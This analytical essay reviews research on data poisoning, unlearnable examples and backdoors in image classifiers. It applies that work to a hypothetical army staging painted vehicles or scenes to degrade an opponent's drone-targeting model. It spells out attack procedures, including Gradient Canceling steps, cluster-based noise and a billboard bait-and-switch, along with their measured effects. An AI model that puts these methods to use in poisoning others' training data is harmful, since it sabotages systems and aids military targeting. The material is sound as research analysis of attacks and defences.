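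Allowing for some harm from the altered images changes the estimate very little. In the ImageNet test with 20% altered, the model trained on the mixture scored 2.61 points below one trained on the full ordinary set. That gap includes both the effect of losing ordinary images and the harm done by the altered ones. Scaled down in proportion to 0.9% altered, it is about 0.12 points. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments altered less than 10% of the images, and it does not cover images designed to do damage in small numbers.

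Making 20% of the images unlearnable would lower the opponent's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, which does not deny it a working model. At 80% the drop is 7 to 13 points, which might matter for a model that was already barely good enough. But the CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch still get at least 84% of test images right, and the army would have to alter four-fifths of the images the opponent collects to get even this result.

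### Where CIFAR-10 is a poor guide

The exact numbers are not a reliable guide to military footage. Losing 20% of the images lowered accuracy by about three times as many points on ImageNet as in the same researchers' CIFAR-10 test, and none of these studies measured how accuracy falls for a detector that has to find a small vehicle in a cluttered frame. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, with accuracy falling little when the first few per cent of images are missing and then faster as more are lost.

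The share of images altered can also be a misleading measure of the damage to a model. CIFAR-10 is a collection of separate small photographs, whereas one drone flight can yield hundreds of frames of the same vehicle from nearly the same angle. Losing a random fifth of those frames would barely reduce the model's accuracy, because the remaining frames show the same thing, but losing a fifth of the flights would reduce it more. An army that stages a scene affects every frame of it, so the share of scenes it controls is probably a better guide to the damage than its share of frames.

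Most importantly, Huang and colleagues chose the images to alter at random. When they altered 80% of CIFAR-10, about a thousand ordinary photographs of each class remained, with the same mix of angles and backgrounds as the rest. An army can affect only images of its own vehicles, in the places where it operates. It might therefore spoil most of the opponent's winter photographs, or most of those of one type of vehicle. The average drop in accuracy from losing random images would then greatly understate the drop on those images.

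## One object class made unlearnable

An army that owns every example of a vehicle type can stage nearly all the images of that class while affecting under 1% of the whole training set. Huang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this on CIFAR-10. They added error-minimizing noise to all 5,000 training images of the "bird" class, left the other nine classes alone and trained ResNet-18 on the full set. With class-wise noise, the network misclassified almost every unaltered test photograph of a bird. Sample-wise noise caused fewer of these errors. Accuracy on the other nine classes barely fell, and the network rarely mistook other objects for birds.

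Cai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their FUSE noise. Accuracy on unaltered bird images fell to nearly 0%, while the other classes were largely unaffected. The model again mistook birds for other classes but rarely the reverse. The same happened when they altered several classes at once.

Two further tests by Huang and colleagues come closer to an army's position, because the attacker had less information. In one, they made noise from ImageNet and added it to the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 (airplane, car, ship and truck). The network failed on all four and performed as usual on the six animal classes. In the other, they made noise for the CIFAR-10 ships and added the altered ships to CIFAR-100, as if somebody else had gathered them into a larger collection. Early in training, the network recognized 60% of the unaltered ships, and the researchers suspect this was because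 ships share features with other classes in CIFAR-100. By the end of training, it could not recognize ships.

### A mark that only some classes carry

The most detailed figures come from *ARMOR* (2025), which proposes noise designed to survive data augmentation, the random distortions that model trainers apply to their images. The researchers altered every image in some classes and none in the rest. The table shows their results for error-minimizing noise, with accuracy measured on unaltered test images.

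| Classes altered | Altered classes, sample-wise noise | Altered classes, class-wise noise | Other classes, sample-wise noise | Other classes, class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 7.65% | 11.30% | 94.41% | 94.36% |
| 5 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 2.96% | 1.32% | 97.22% | 97.28% |
| 8 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 1.48% | 0.68% | 98.20% | 98.60% |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 22.90% | 10.80% | 71.53% | 72.30% |
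| 20 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 15.65% | 4.60% | 71.60% | 74.06% |

The noise still works when fewer classes contain it, though slightly less well. These runs used no augmentation, which favours the attacker. When all of CIFAR-10 contained sample-wise noise, an automatic augmentation method raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 25.08% to 56.05%.

The same study's results for error-maximizing noise help to explain the table. This noise did little when every CIFAR-10 image carried a sample-wise version of it, leaving ResNet-18 at 91.10% accuracy. When only two classes carried it, accuracy on those two fell to 10.85%. The likely reason is that the presence of noise helps a network predict a label only if some classes lack it. Every training image without noise belongs to an unaltered class, so the network learns to rule out the altered classes when the noise is missing, as it always is when the model is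 in use.

This would also explain why the errors go in only one direction, and why accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 classes rises as more classes are altered, since the network has fewer labels left to confuse. If this explanation is right, spoiling one class is easier than spoiling a whole dataset, because the noise only has to distinguish that class from the others.

Making one class unlearnable does not make the model worse than one trained only on the clean images. If the trainer had deleted the bird photographs, the model would have recognized no birds either. But a trainer with no pictures of type T knows the class is missing, while one with 500 staged pictures may believe it is covered, and tests on held-out images with the same staging will support that belief.

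### Fifty faces among ten thousand

Huang and colleagues' face recognition experiment is the closest of these tests to type T in overall share. They used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, and altered the training photographs of 50 of them (0.47%). The trained network recognized the 50 people in 16% of their unaltered test photographs, compared with 86% for the other 10,525.

So the effect on a class survives, though not completely, even when the altered images are a tiny part of the set. Guessing among 10,575 people would be right about 0.01% of the time, and the network did better than that, so it had evidently learned something about the 50 faces from the altered photographs.

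The same partly altered set did much less damage to face verification. A verification system doesn't need a class for each person. Its network computes a list of numbers (the features) for each of two photographs, and the system accepts the pair as one person if the lists are similar enough. The model still performed well on the 50 altered identities, though less well than on the others. Huang and colleagues explain that a few altered identities cannot stop a network from learning general facial features from everyone else, and cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good feature extractor.

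Vehicles probably behave similarly. Whatever the attacker does to T, the network still learns about hulls, wheels, tracks and turrets from the other 49,500 images in the invented training set. A trainer who distrusted the class could ignore the label "T" and compare each new vehicle with a few trusted photographs of T. The attacker would have spoiled one output of the classifier but left the features needed to tell T from other vehicles largely intact. The comparison may work less well on a small, half-hidden vehicle filmed from a drone, since the faces in these collections are large and clearly visible.

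### What 50 clean photographs are worth

Type T is harder for the attacker than the birds or the 50 faces because a tenth of its images are clean, whereas the researchers altered every training image of the chosen classes in the class tests above. Even a few clean images would give the network examples of T without the mark, but we can't determine from these tests how many it would need to learn to recognize T without it.

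The closest evidence is old and concerns a different kind of noise. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) altered photographs of a person so that a network's features for them resembled somebody else's. A model trained on such photographs learns to associate the person with the wrong features and fails to recognise them in ordinary pictures. When the trainer had only altered photographs, the model failed to identify the person at least 95% of the time in most tests. Once more than 15% of the person's training photographs were unaltered, it failed less than 39% of the time.

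With 10% of its images clean, T is slightly below that threshold. The threshold may well be different for vehicles and for error-minimizing noise, but clean images still work against the attacker, who can lose most of the effect by missing about one photograph in seven.

The number of clean photographs probably matters as well as their share. In the autoregressive-noise experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained from scratch on 250 clean images per class reached about 75% accuracy. T has only 50 clean images, a fifth of that number, but the network can also build its features from thousands of clean images of other vehicles. Because those 50 images are 0.1% of the set, a network could reach a low average loss while getting them wrong, or memorize them without learning to recognize T in general. A trainer who knew which images were clean could show them to the network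 more often.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a newer method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. It adds noise designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. They say the method provably does this and remains effective when the trainer also has clean images. But a proof about the altered images would not remove any information from the 50 clean ones. To deny T, the altered images would have to interfere with what the network learns from the clean ones, not merely contribute nothing useful.

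*Fawkes* tests one form of such interference. Users alter their own photographs and also control a second account under another name, whose pictures they alter to have features like those of their ordinary photographs. The trainer's model then has two names for the same region of features. Protection stayed above 87% while the trainer's share of ordinary photographs was below 31%, but the experiment assumed that the user knew which feature extractor the trainer had. An army would also need vehicles that labellers correctly call trucks but that a network can hardly tell from T, and nothing in the face experiments suggests that it could build them.

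### Where more clean images could come from

Shan and colleagues concede that their method is weaker against someone trying to recognize a particular person, because a determined tracker can follow that person and take new photographs. A wartime opponent is that kind of tracker and would not be limited to 50 images.

If T was in service before the staging began, older photographs exist and the attacker can't withdraw them. Exported vehicles have the same shape, and their owners have no reason to paint them in the attacker's pattern. Parades and arms fairs provide sharp pictures, but mostly from ground level and in good light, so a network may learn little from them about how T looks from 200 metres above a muddy treeline. Allies may have filmed T in another theatre. Ukraine's decision to open its battlefield data to Britain shows that states share such material.

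A captured vehicle is more useful than any of these, because the trainer can repaint it, drive it into a field and film it with the same drones that will later search for others of its type. If that produced 450 clean frames, T would have 500 clean images against 450 staged ones, and the attacker's share of the class would fall from 90% to 47%. The new frames would be less useful than 450 separate sightings because they would all show one vehicle, but they would have the right angles and distances.

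A trainer with no vehicle to film can build a three-dimensional model of T from photographs or drawings and render it from any angle. The attacker cannot contaminate these rendered images, but they are a weaker substitute for real footage because their texture and lighting differ, and a network may learn those differences instead of the vehicle.

A pretrained network may also recognize the class already. Cai and colleagues found that CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures paired with text, classified 79.21% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before any training on the CIFAR-10 training set. That result may not hold for a rare military vehicle, because CIFAR-10 classes such as birds and trucks are far more common on the internet.

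The attacker's best case requires a new type of vehicle that nobody photographed before the staging began, no other country operates and the opponent has not captured. Such a vehicle probably exists in small numbers, and the opponent may not need a separate class for it.

### The label the attacker cannot see

The attacker's share of the class depends on how the trainer labels T. Suppose T is a tank and the hypothetical training set has 5,000 images of tanks of all types.

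| Trainer's label for T | Images with that label | Staged images | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "T" | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| "tank" | 5,000 | 450 | 9% |
| "vehicle" | 50,000 | 450 | 0.9% |

If the label is "tank", the network learns what a tank looks like from 4,550 clean images, and it will probably recognize an unmarked T because T looks like other tanks. The menu of Ukraine's Avengers Labs, which includes tanks in winter and trucks at night, suggests broad labels are common in practice, though developers may also use finer ones.

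Narrow labels also help the attacker by giving the model more wrong answers to choose from. Shan and colleagues found that their protection rose from 68% when the model had labels for only 2 people to over 99% when it had labels for more than 6. But confusing one type of tank with another is often harmless to the side using the model, because a drone sent to hit any tank will still attack one it has mistaken for a different type. The bird tests measured only whether a classifier, which has to choose some label, chose the wrong one. They did not test whether a detector would miss the object altogether.

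An attacker unsure which labels the trainer will use could give each vehicle type its own pattern and hope that the patterns still work if the trainer merges the types. A small test by Huang and colleagues offers some support for this. They made two class-wise patterns for each CIFAR-10 class and gave each image one of the two at random. ResNet-18 reached 25.41% accuracy, compared with 16.42% when every class had a single pattern, so a class can contain two patterns and still be hard to learn. With stronger data augmentation, accuracy was 56.20%. The test altered every image, so it doesn't show whether a merged class would be hard to learn if most of its tanks carried no pattern.

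### Noise made without knowing the labels

*Unlearnable Clusters* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) deals with the label problem directly. The researchers first showed that existing noise depends on the labels used to make it. When they made noise for CIFAR-10 images using the labels an ImageNet network assigned to those images, a trainer using the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels could still learn from them.

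Their own method replaces labels with groups of similar-looking images:

1. A pretrained network, f, computes features for every image.
2. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the images into groups with similar features. The default is 10 groups, however many classes the trainer may use.
3. For each group i, a small generator network produces one noise pattern, δᵢ, that all images in the group share. The attacker trains it to minimize the sum of d(f(x + δᵢ), μⱼ) over the images x in the group, where μⱼ is the centre of a different group and d is a distance. The noise therefore moves the whole group towards the wrong centre. No pixel value changes by more than 16/255.

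This can work without the labels because images that look alike usually get the same label, whichever labels the trainer picks. The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images after training from scratch on sets in which every image was altered. The last two columns differ in the network that supplied the features, either an ImageNet classifier or CLIP.

| Training set | No noise | Error-minimizing noise | Clusters, ImageNet features | Clusters, CLIP features |
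|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62.31% | 52.96% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Cars | 67.18% | 54.43% | 33.57% | 4.74% |
| Food | 78.97% | 75.47% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| ImageNet subset | 77.76% | 74.20% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

The method also worked when the researchers merged the 37 classes of Pets into as few as 5, and accuracy was close to guessing each time. The strongest version cut accuracy on Cars from 48.45% to 22.47% on one commercial training service and from 83.74% to 11.49% on another. The researchers did not know the internal methods of either service.

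A trainer might have trouble noticing the damage, because the model scored over 60% on Pets test images that carried the noise. A normal model scores about the same on images without it, so the result looks neither too low nor suspiciously high.

Besides not knowing the labels, an army has pictures only of its own vehicles and must guess at the rest of the training set, whereas the researchers had the whole set to sort into groups. Grouping the army's pictures might separate snowy scenes from forest scenes instead of one vehicle type from another. The researchers also assume in their main tests that every image carries noise.

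*Unlearnable Clusters* also relaxed that assumption by leaving some Pets classes clean and altering the others. Adding the altered classes to the training data barely changed the model's accuracy compared with training on the clean classes alone. An attacker using this method therefore doesn't need to know the trainer's labels, but still needs to control nearly all the images of whatever the trainer wants to recognize.

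## How much damage a small share of added images can do

In most of the experiments so far, the altered images were useless for training. In other work, researchers try to harm the model by adding a few images to a complete clean set. The clean-only baseline is then the accuracy without the additions, so the added images caused any drop below it.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added 3% as many poisoned images as there were clean ones. They treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first by choosing the added images, P, and the trainer replies by fitting a network to P and the clean images, D, together:

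max over P of L(V, w*), where w* minimizes L(D ∪ P, w)

Here L is the loss, w the network's weights, and V a separate set of clean images on which the attacker measures the damage. The attack is difficult because a poisoned image affects the loss on V only through the weights that training produces. The researchers' method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), estimates how those weights would shift if the poisoned images changed, and uses the estimate to increase the loss on V. A generator network makes the poisoned images by altering ordinary training images, which keep their correct labels.

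The table shows the results. MNIST is a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

| Training set | Model | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with 3% added | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 96.54% | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% | 1.11 |
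| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 65.15% | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 89.41% | 5.54 |

These images did more harm than images with error-minimizing noise. In the same test, adding 3% of images with that noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points. Adding 3% of mislabelled images lowered it by 0.16 points, and the two MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points each even when as many mislabelled digits were added as there were clean ones. But the more harmful images still left ResNet-18 usable, at 89% accuracy, and that attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

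The size of the training set also matters. Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks on increasingly large training sets containing only the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison at 3%. Both attacks did less damage as the set grew. One of them had looked effective in earlier work with 1,000 training images, but on the full MNIST set it lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks by only 0.37 and 0.09 points. So an opponent with millions of frames may be harder to poison than these experiments suggest, even if the attacker could keep its share constant. However, the researchers did not show this for TGDA, and size is not the only factor, since CIFAR-10 is almost as large as MNIST and models trained on it lost more accuracy.

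### When poison can produce a chosen model

In 2023 Lu and colleagues asked whether the results were weak because the attacks were poor or because there was a limit no attack could exceed. Their answer starts from the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights against the gradient and settles only where the average gradient over all the training images is zero.

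Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of bad weights, w. Lu and colleagues call w reachable if some set of added images makes the average gradient zero there:

g(μ) + r·g(ν) = 0

In this formula, g(μ) is the average gradient at w over the clean images, g(ν) is the average over the poisoned ones, and r is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. Because w fits the clean images badly, their gradient moves the weights away from w, and the poisoned images have to cancel it with an equal and opposite gradient. If the gradient from a single image is limited in size, a handful of poisoned images cannot cancel thousands of clean ones, so the attacker needs some minimum share. Unlearnable examples are the limiting case in which the attacker alters every image and there is no clean gradient left to cancel.

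Training can settle at w only if the gradient there can reach zero. Even then, it may settle elsewhere, because a neural network can have many points where the gradient is zero.

### The threshold for logistic regression

Lu and colleagues could calculate the minimum exactly for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes. The loss on an image is ln(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the model's score for that image, positive if the model favours the correct label and negative if it favours the wrong one.

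The calculation uses only the component of g along w. The inner product ⟨w, g⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, is the rate at which the loss rises when all the weights grow in proportion. This growth makes the model more confident without changing its answers. For a single image, the inner product is −t/(1 + e^t).

If the bad model gets an image wrong, t is negative and the inner product is positive. The inner product has no upper limit, since a more confident mistake pulls harder towards smaller weights. To balance this, the attacker needs images with a negative inner product, which are the ones the bad model gets right. Their pull is limited, because it is close to zero both when the model is barely right, where t is close to zero, and when it is right and very confident, where almost no loss is left to reduce. The pull is strongest at t ≈ 1.28, where the model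 gives the correct label a probability of 78%, and its size there is about 0.28. The exact size is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, which returns the number z for which z·e^z equals the input.

Since r poisoned images per clean one can contribute at most 0.28r, the balance requires

r ≥ τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e) ≈ ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28

If the inner product over the clean images is 0.05, τ is about 0.18. The attacker must then add about 18% as many images as the trainer already has, or about 9,000 to a clean set of 50,000, and no better design can reduce that number. With r at 0.91%, as in the invented example of type T, the attacker can reach only models whose inner product is 0.0025 or less. Meeting the threshold is also enough to reach the model if the attacker can give the added images any values.

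A single added image can have a larger effect when there are more classes. For ten classes the limit is about 1.1 instead of 0.28, so an inner product of 0.05 rules out only shares of added images below about 4.5%. For neural networks the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

The threshold τ limits which exact weights an attacker can produce, but it does not set a minimum share for doing damage, because it depends heavily on how confident the bad model is. A model that got every clean image wrong while giving the wrong label a probability of about 52% would have an inner product of 0.05 and a threshold of 18%. If it gave the wrong label 95%, its accuracy would still be zero, but the inner product would be about 2.8 and the attacker would need more than ten poisoned images for every clean one. Lu and colleagues point this out too. When they halved the weights of a bad MNIST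 logistic regression, its accuracy stayed the same but τ fell from 115% to 54%. Aiming at the halved weights with 3% poison lowered the trained model's accuracy by 44.11 points, compared with 22.97 for the original weights.

Least-squares regression has no such threshold, so in principle any share above zero is enough. It predicts a number, such as the distance to a vehicle, and its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction, w·x, and the recorded answer, y. The gradient, (w·x − y)x, grows without limit as y moves away from the prediction, so one example with an extreme enough answer can outweigh any quantity of clean data. In a test on synthetic data, the attack reached its target at every share, although the poisoned points lay further from the clean ones when the share was smaller.

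This exception would not help an army, because it depends on the attacker choosing y. If y can only be 1 or −1, one example's pull towards larger weights is at most 1/4, and there is again a threshold.

### Gradient Canceling

The 2023 study also turned the balance condition into an attack, called Gradient Canceling, which works in four steps:

1. The attacker takes a trained model and directly overwrites its weights so that its accuracy collapses. The damaged model is the target.
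2. It computes the average gradient of the clean training images at the target.
3. It takes a random sample of ordinary training images, keeps their labels, and adjusts their pixel values to make the combined gradient, g(μ) + r·g(ν), as small as possible.
4. The trainer then trains a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

The next table shows the points of accuracy lost. The target's own loss is the accuracy the model would lose if the attacker overwrote its weights directly. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training photographs.

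| Training set and model | Accuracy without poison | Target's own loss | τ | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 115% | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 248% | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 98% | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 129% | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
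| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 108% | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

A 3% share of poisoned images is far below every threshold in the table but still does considerable damage. Training does not reach the attacker's target, but it produces a worse model than it would have without the poison. ResNet-18 loses two and a half times as many points as it did under TGDA.

Adding more poison brings diminishing returns, however. Raising the amount from 3% to 100% of the number of clean images lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by only another 4.6 points. At that level, half of the trainer's images are poison, yet the network still gets about 77% of the test images right. By the rough standard of the Ukrainian detector, which finds 70% of its targets, the network might still be good enough to use.

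The smallest share in the study, 0.8%, is close to the army's 0.91%. Lu and colleagues added that share of poisoned images to MNIST while testing a defence. Before they applied the defence, accuracy fell by 8.25 points for logistic regression and by 2.25 and 2.77 points for the two networks. That is far more than the twentieth of a point an opponent would lose if 0.9% of its images were useless. It makes little difference whether the poisoned images are added to the clean ones or replace some of them. At 3%, random replacement lowered the three MNIST models' accuracy by between 0.07 and 0.25 points more than addition did.

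The attack can push pixel values outside the range of the clean images, making parts of a picture darker than black or brighter than white, so no camera could have taken many of these pictures. When the researchers clipped the values back to that range, the damage from 3% poison on MNIST fell by about 40 to 50%, from 22.79 points to 11.28 for logistic regression (in a separate set of results), from 6.10 to 3.25 for the three-layer network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional one.

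### A bound for the worst case

Kearns and Li studied a similar question in 1988. In their malicious-noise model, an attacker can replace each training example with probability η, choosing both the new example and its label. They showed that in the worst case no learning method can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). This limit is about 3.1% when 3% of the examples are corrupted, and about 0.91% when 0.9% are.

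The argument needs only two possible rules that disagree about one kind of input. Suppose a certain outline is a tank under one rule and a truck under the other, and appears in a fraction e of ordinary images. The attacker replaces a share η of the training set with images of that outline carrying the wrong label, so correctly labelled images of it make up (1 − η)e of the set. If η equals (1 − η)e, the learner sees the outline labelled "tank" and "truck" equally often, and the training data would be the same whichever rule was true. The learner has to choose one label, and if the other is correct, it gets every image of that outline wrong. Its error is then e, which equals η/(1 − η).

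The bound limits what a learner can guarantee and does not predict the damage in a given case. It assumes that the ambiguous outline is exactly as common as the attacker needs and that nothing else in the data resolves the ambiguity. Real image collections may not meet these conditions, and a real network can lose much more than the bound, as ResNet-18 did at 3%. Lu and colleagues distinguish their work from this tradition because they use datasets that arise in practice and leave the labels correct.

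For an army, control over the labels matters most. In the invented example, the trainer has 50 ordinary photographs of type T. An attacker who could write labels might cancel their effect by adding 50 similar photographs labelled as something else, or 0.1% of the set. An attacker who can only change how T looks has no method that needs so few images.

### Attacks since 2024

Many trainers now keep a pretrained network fixed as a feature extractor and train only a final linear layer on their own images. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding 3% poisoned images to such a trainer's data on CIFAR-10. With no limit on pixel values, the Gradient Canceling attack did severe damage, but the images looked like noise and their values were up to about 100 times larger than normal. When the researchers clipped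 the values and penalized differences from the original photographs, most of the damage disappeared.

They then devised a stronger attack, feature matching. It first computes the features the poisoned images should have, then alters real photographs until the extractor produces roughly those features. A penalty keeps each photograph close to its original. The table shows the points lost with 3% poisoned images added, for extractors pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself and on ImageNet.

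| Attack | Extractor from CIFAR-10 (89.71% without poison) | Extractor from ImageNet (93.03% without poison) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, close to the originals | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, stronger penalty | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, weaker penalty | 12.44 | 33.45 |

The last figure means the classifier is just under 60% accurate. The poisoned images still resemble photographs, though about a tenth of those in the ImageNet case had abnormal pixel values. This result is the most worrying in the series for a trainer who relies on a public pretrained network, because the attacker can download the same network. The attacker in these tests also had the trainer's clean images, which an army would not have.

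A year later Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calculated the effect of the training data on the finished model directly instead of estimating it. Their poisoning attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%. In their comparison Gradient Canceling lowered it only to 91%, although its inventors report a loss of almost 14 points for ResNet-18. The damage from a given method therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and the training recipe, so the table for Gradient Canceling can't be used to predict how much accuracy an unfamiliar opponent would lose. The new method also requires a lot of control over training. It replays the training run with the same image order and random distortions, and the researchers had to redesign the training routine because a standard one often gave infinite gradients.

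*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) makes the most extreme claim, reporting that as little as 1% of poisoned data reduced an image classifier's accuracy to that of guessing. The attacker sees the network's current weights at every training step and makes new poison for that step, choosing both the images and their labels. Bouaziz and colleagues call this a worst-case scenario, and note that attackers who must prepare their poison once, in advance, have achieved only slight losses in accuracy. An army must also prepare its poison in advance, because the cameras take its pictures before training begins.

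A small share of poisoned images is much better at planting a backdoor than at causing general damage. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports that poisoning 1%, 2% or 5% of the training data left very small models' accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. On one dataset with 1% poison, the attacker's mark worked 97% of the time at its weakest setting. On a synthetic dataset with the same share, success ranged from 8% to 70% depending on the strength of the mark. Planting a backdoor may be easier because no clean image carries the mark, so the gradients from clean images only weakly oppose learning it, whereas general damage has to overcome the gradients from all of them.

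### An attacker who can only stage scenes

In the 2023 theory, the attacker chooses its poison from a set of permitted images. Shrinking that set leaves fewer gradients to choose from, so it never makes new models reachable and usually puts some out of reach. The threshold τ assumes no limits on the images. An army limited in which images it can add would still need a share of at least τ, but it may need a much larger one, or be unable to reach the target model at any share.

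The tightest limit on the attack is how far the attacker can control the pixels. In Lu and colleagues' proof for linear models, the poison lies along the clean gradient itself, so each poisoned image is a scaled copy of one abstract pattern across the whole frame. An attacker who paints a vehicle does not choose the mud, trees and sky around it, which contribute gradients of their own. Paint also has a limited range of brightness, which matters most when the share of added images is small, because each image must then have a larger effect on training. In the 2024 tests, unrestricted pixel values were about 100 times normal at 3% added but only 5 times normal at 100%.

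The army cannot decide which images enter the set either. Cancelling the clean gradient requires particular images in particular numbers. If the trainer keeps only half of them, half of the intended gradient is missing, and if the drone films the vehicle from another angle, the gradient points in a different direction. Gradient Canceling also starts from a random sample of the whole training set, so its poisoned images have labels from every class, while nearly all of an army's staged images are labelled as its own vehicles.

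An attacker with missing knowledge can no longer work out which images lead to the reachable models, although the set of those models stays the same. Not knowing the trainer's network may be the smaller problem. In the 2022 transfer tests on MNIST, poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network worked on all three models, and accuracy fell by 3.22 points for logistic regression and 1.47 for the three-layer network. An attacker can therefore prepare poison against a capable network of its own and hope that it also works on the trainer's.

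The clean images are harder to do without, because the attacker has to cancel g(μ), the average gradient over them. An army could substitute its own drone footage, much as Bouaziz and colleagues gave their attacker a separate set of similar images. But those images came from the same source as the trainer's, and the attacker could adjust the attack at every step. An army would have to estimate the gradient once, from its own footage, while the opponent trains on images filmed from the other side of the war.

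## Billboards that misled a traffic-light classifier in simulation

The attackers in these studies edit image files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who changes only the scene in front of the camera, while honest people label the images. An army is in much the same position, although the researchers ran the whole experiment on a simulated city street.

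The trainer is a company whose self-driving cars must recognize traffic-light colours. Its classifier works well in town A but poorly in town B, so the company drives a car around B to collect images, has people label them as red, yellow or green, and retrains the network on them. The attacker rents electronic billboards beside some of B's lights. While the car is collecting images, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The animals serve as bait because they predict the label as well as the lamp does and may be easier to see. Once the retrained classifier is in use, the attacker switches the pictures, showing the cat on green, the fish on red and the dog on yellow.

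### How far accuracy fell

Patel and colleagues built the two towns in CARLA, a simulator for testing self-driving cars. Town A had 24 traffic lights and supplied 10,400 images of each colour, and town B had 37 lights and supplied 12,400 of each. The car was never more than 35 metres from the light. The classifier, a ResNet-18 with three possible answers, reached 99.57% accuracy in town A but only 65.51% in town B. Retraining on ordinary images from town B raised its accuracy there to 98.25%. The test images for that result had billboards in them, so billboards alone don't confuse a network that wasn't trained on them.

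The researchers then placed billboards at some or all of B's lights during retraining, choosing the locations at random, and tested each model with the swapped pictures.

| Lights with billboards in training | Share of the 37 lights | Accuracy, test billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, test billboards elsewhere too | Accuracy, test billboards elsewhere and shifted a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
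| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | – | 35% |

Patel and colleagues say the "elsewhere" tests used different billboard locations from those in training. But they label the plotted results as accuracy at all locations, so the figures probably also include the original lights.

Billboards at only three lights lowered accuracy at those lights by 21 points. Assuming every light supplied the same number of test images, accuracy at the other 34 was about 86%, some 12 points below normal, although no training image showed a billboard beside any of them. The network had learned to use the animal pictures wherever they appeared. The choice of picture made little difference. With a different set of images on the billboards at 18 lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%.

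With all 37 lights affected, the network was right in about a third of the images, roughly what random guessing would achieve. It would have got every answer wrong if it had followed only the billboards, because each swapped picture had stood for a different colour in training. In the images it got right, it either still went by the lamp or made a mistake that happened to give the right answer. It therefore relied on the shortcut less consistently than the network trained on fully altered CIFAR-10, whose answers followed the noise in more than 99% of cases.

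Retraining less of the network weakened the attack. With 18 lights affected, accuracy at those lights was 62.41% when the company retrained every weight, 65.66% when it retrained the last 42% of them, and 73.66% when it retrained the last 21%. Patel and colleagues don't report a partly retrained network's accuracy without an attack. If that figure is below 98.25%, part of the remaining loss comes from the limited retraining rather than the attack.

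### No test without the billboards

All the accuracies in the table come from test images with swapped billboards. Patel and colleagues do not report how the same models performed without billboards, which an army would need to know to judge whether it had denied the opponent a working model. With three lights affected, the company still had ordinary images of 34 others, roughly 34,000 in all. Based on the experiments with mixtures of altered and unaltered images, the model would probably have scored close to 98% on a street without billboards. With all 37 affected, the network could have fit the new images without learning what B's lamps look like, and accuracy might have stayed near the old 65.51% or dropped below it.

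The experiment measured something closer to a backdoor, which is what Patel and colleagues call it. An army would have little trouble showing the mark a second time, because the vehicles it marks are the same ones the opponent will later look for, and it can repaint them in between. Swapping one label for another is less useful, since an opponent that mistakes the army's tanks for trucks may still attack them. Like the bird tests, the experiment does not show whether a detector would miss a vehicle altogether.

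The model that was never retrained scored 65.51%. With billboards at nine lights, the retrained model scored 64% at those lights, so under attack the company would have done about as well by not retraining. The comparison is inexact because the 64% comes from images with deliberately misleading billboards at chosen lights, and the 65.51% from town B's general test set. Across the whole town, the retrained model fell below 65.51% only when 18 or more lights had billboards.

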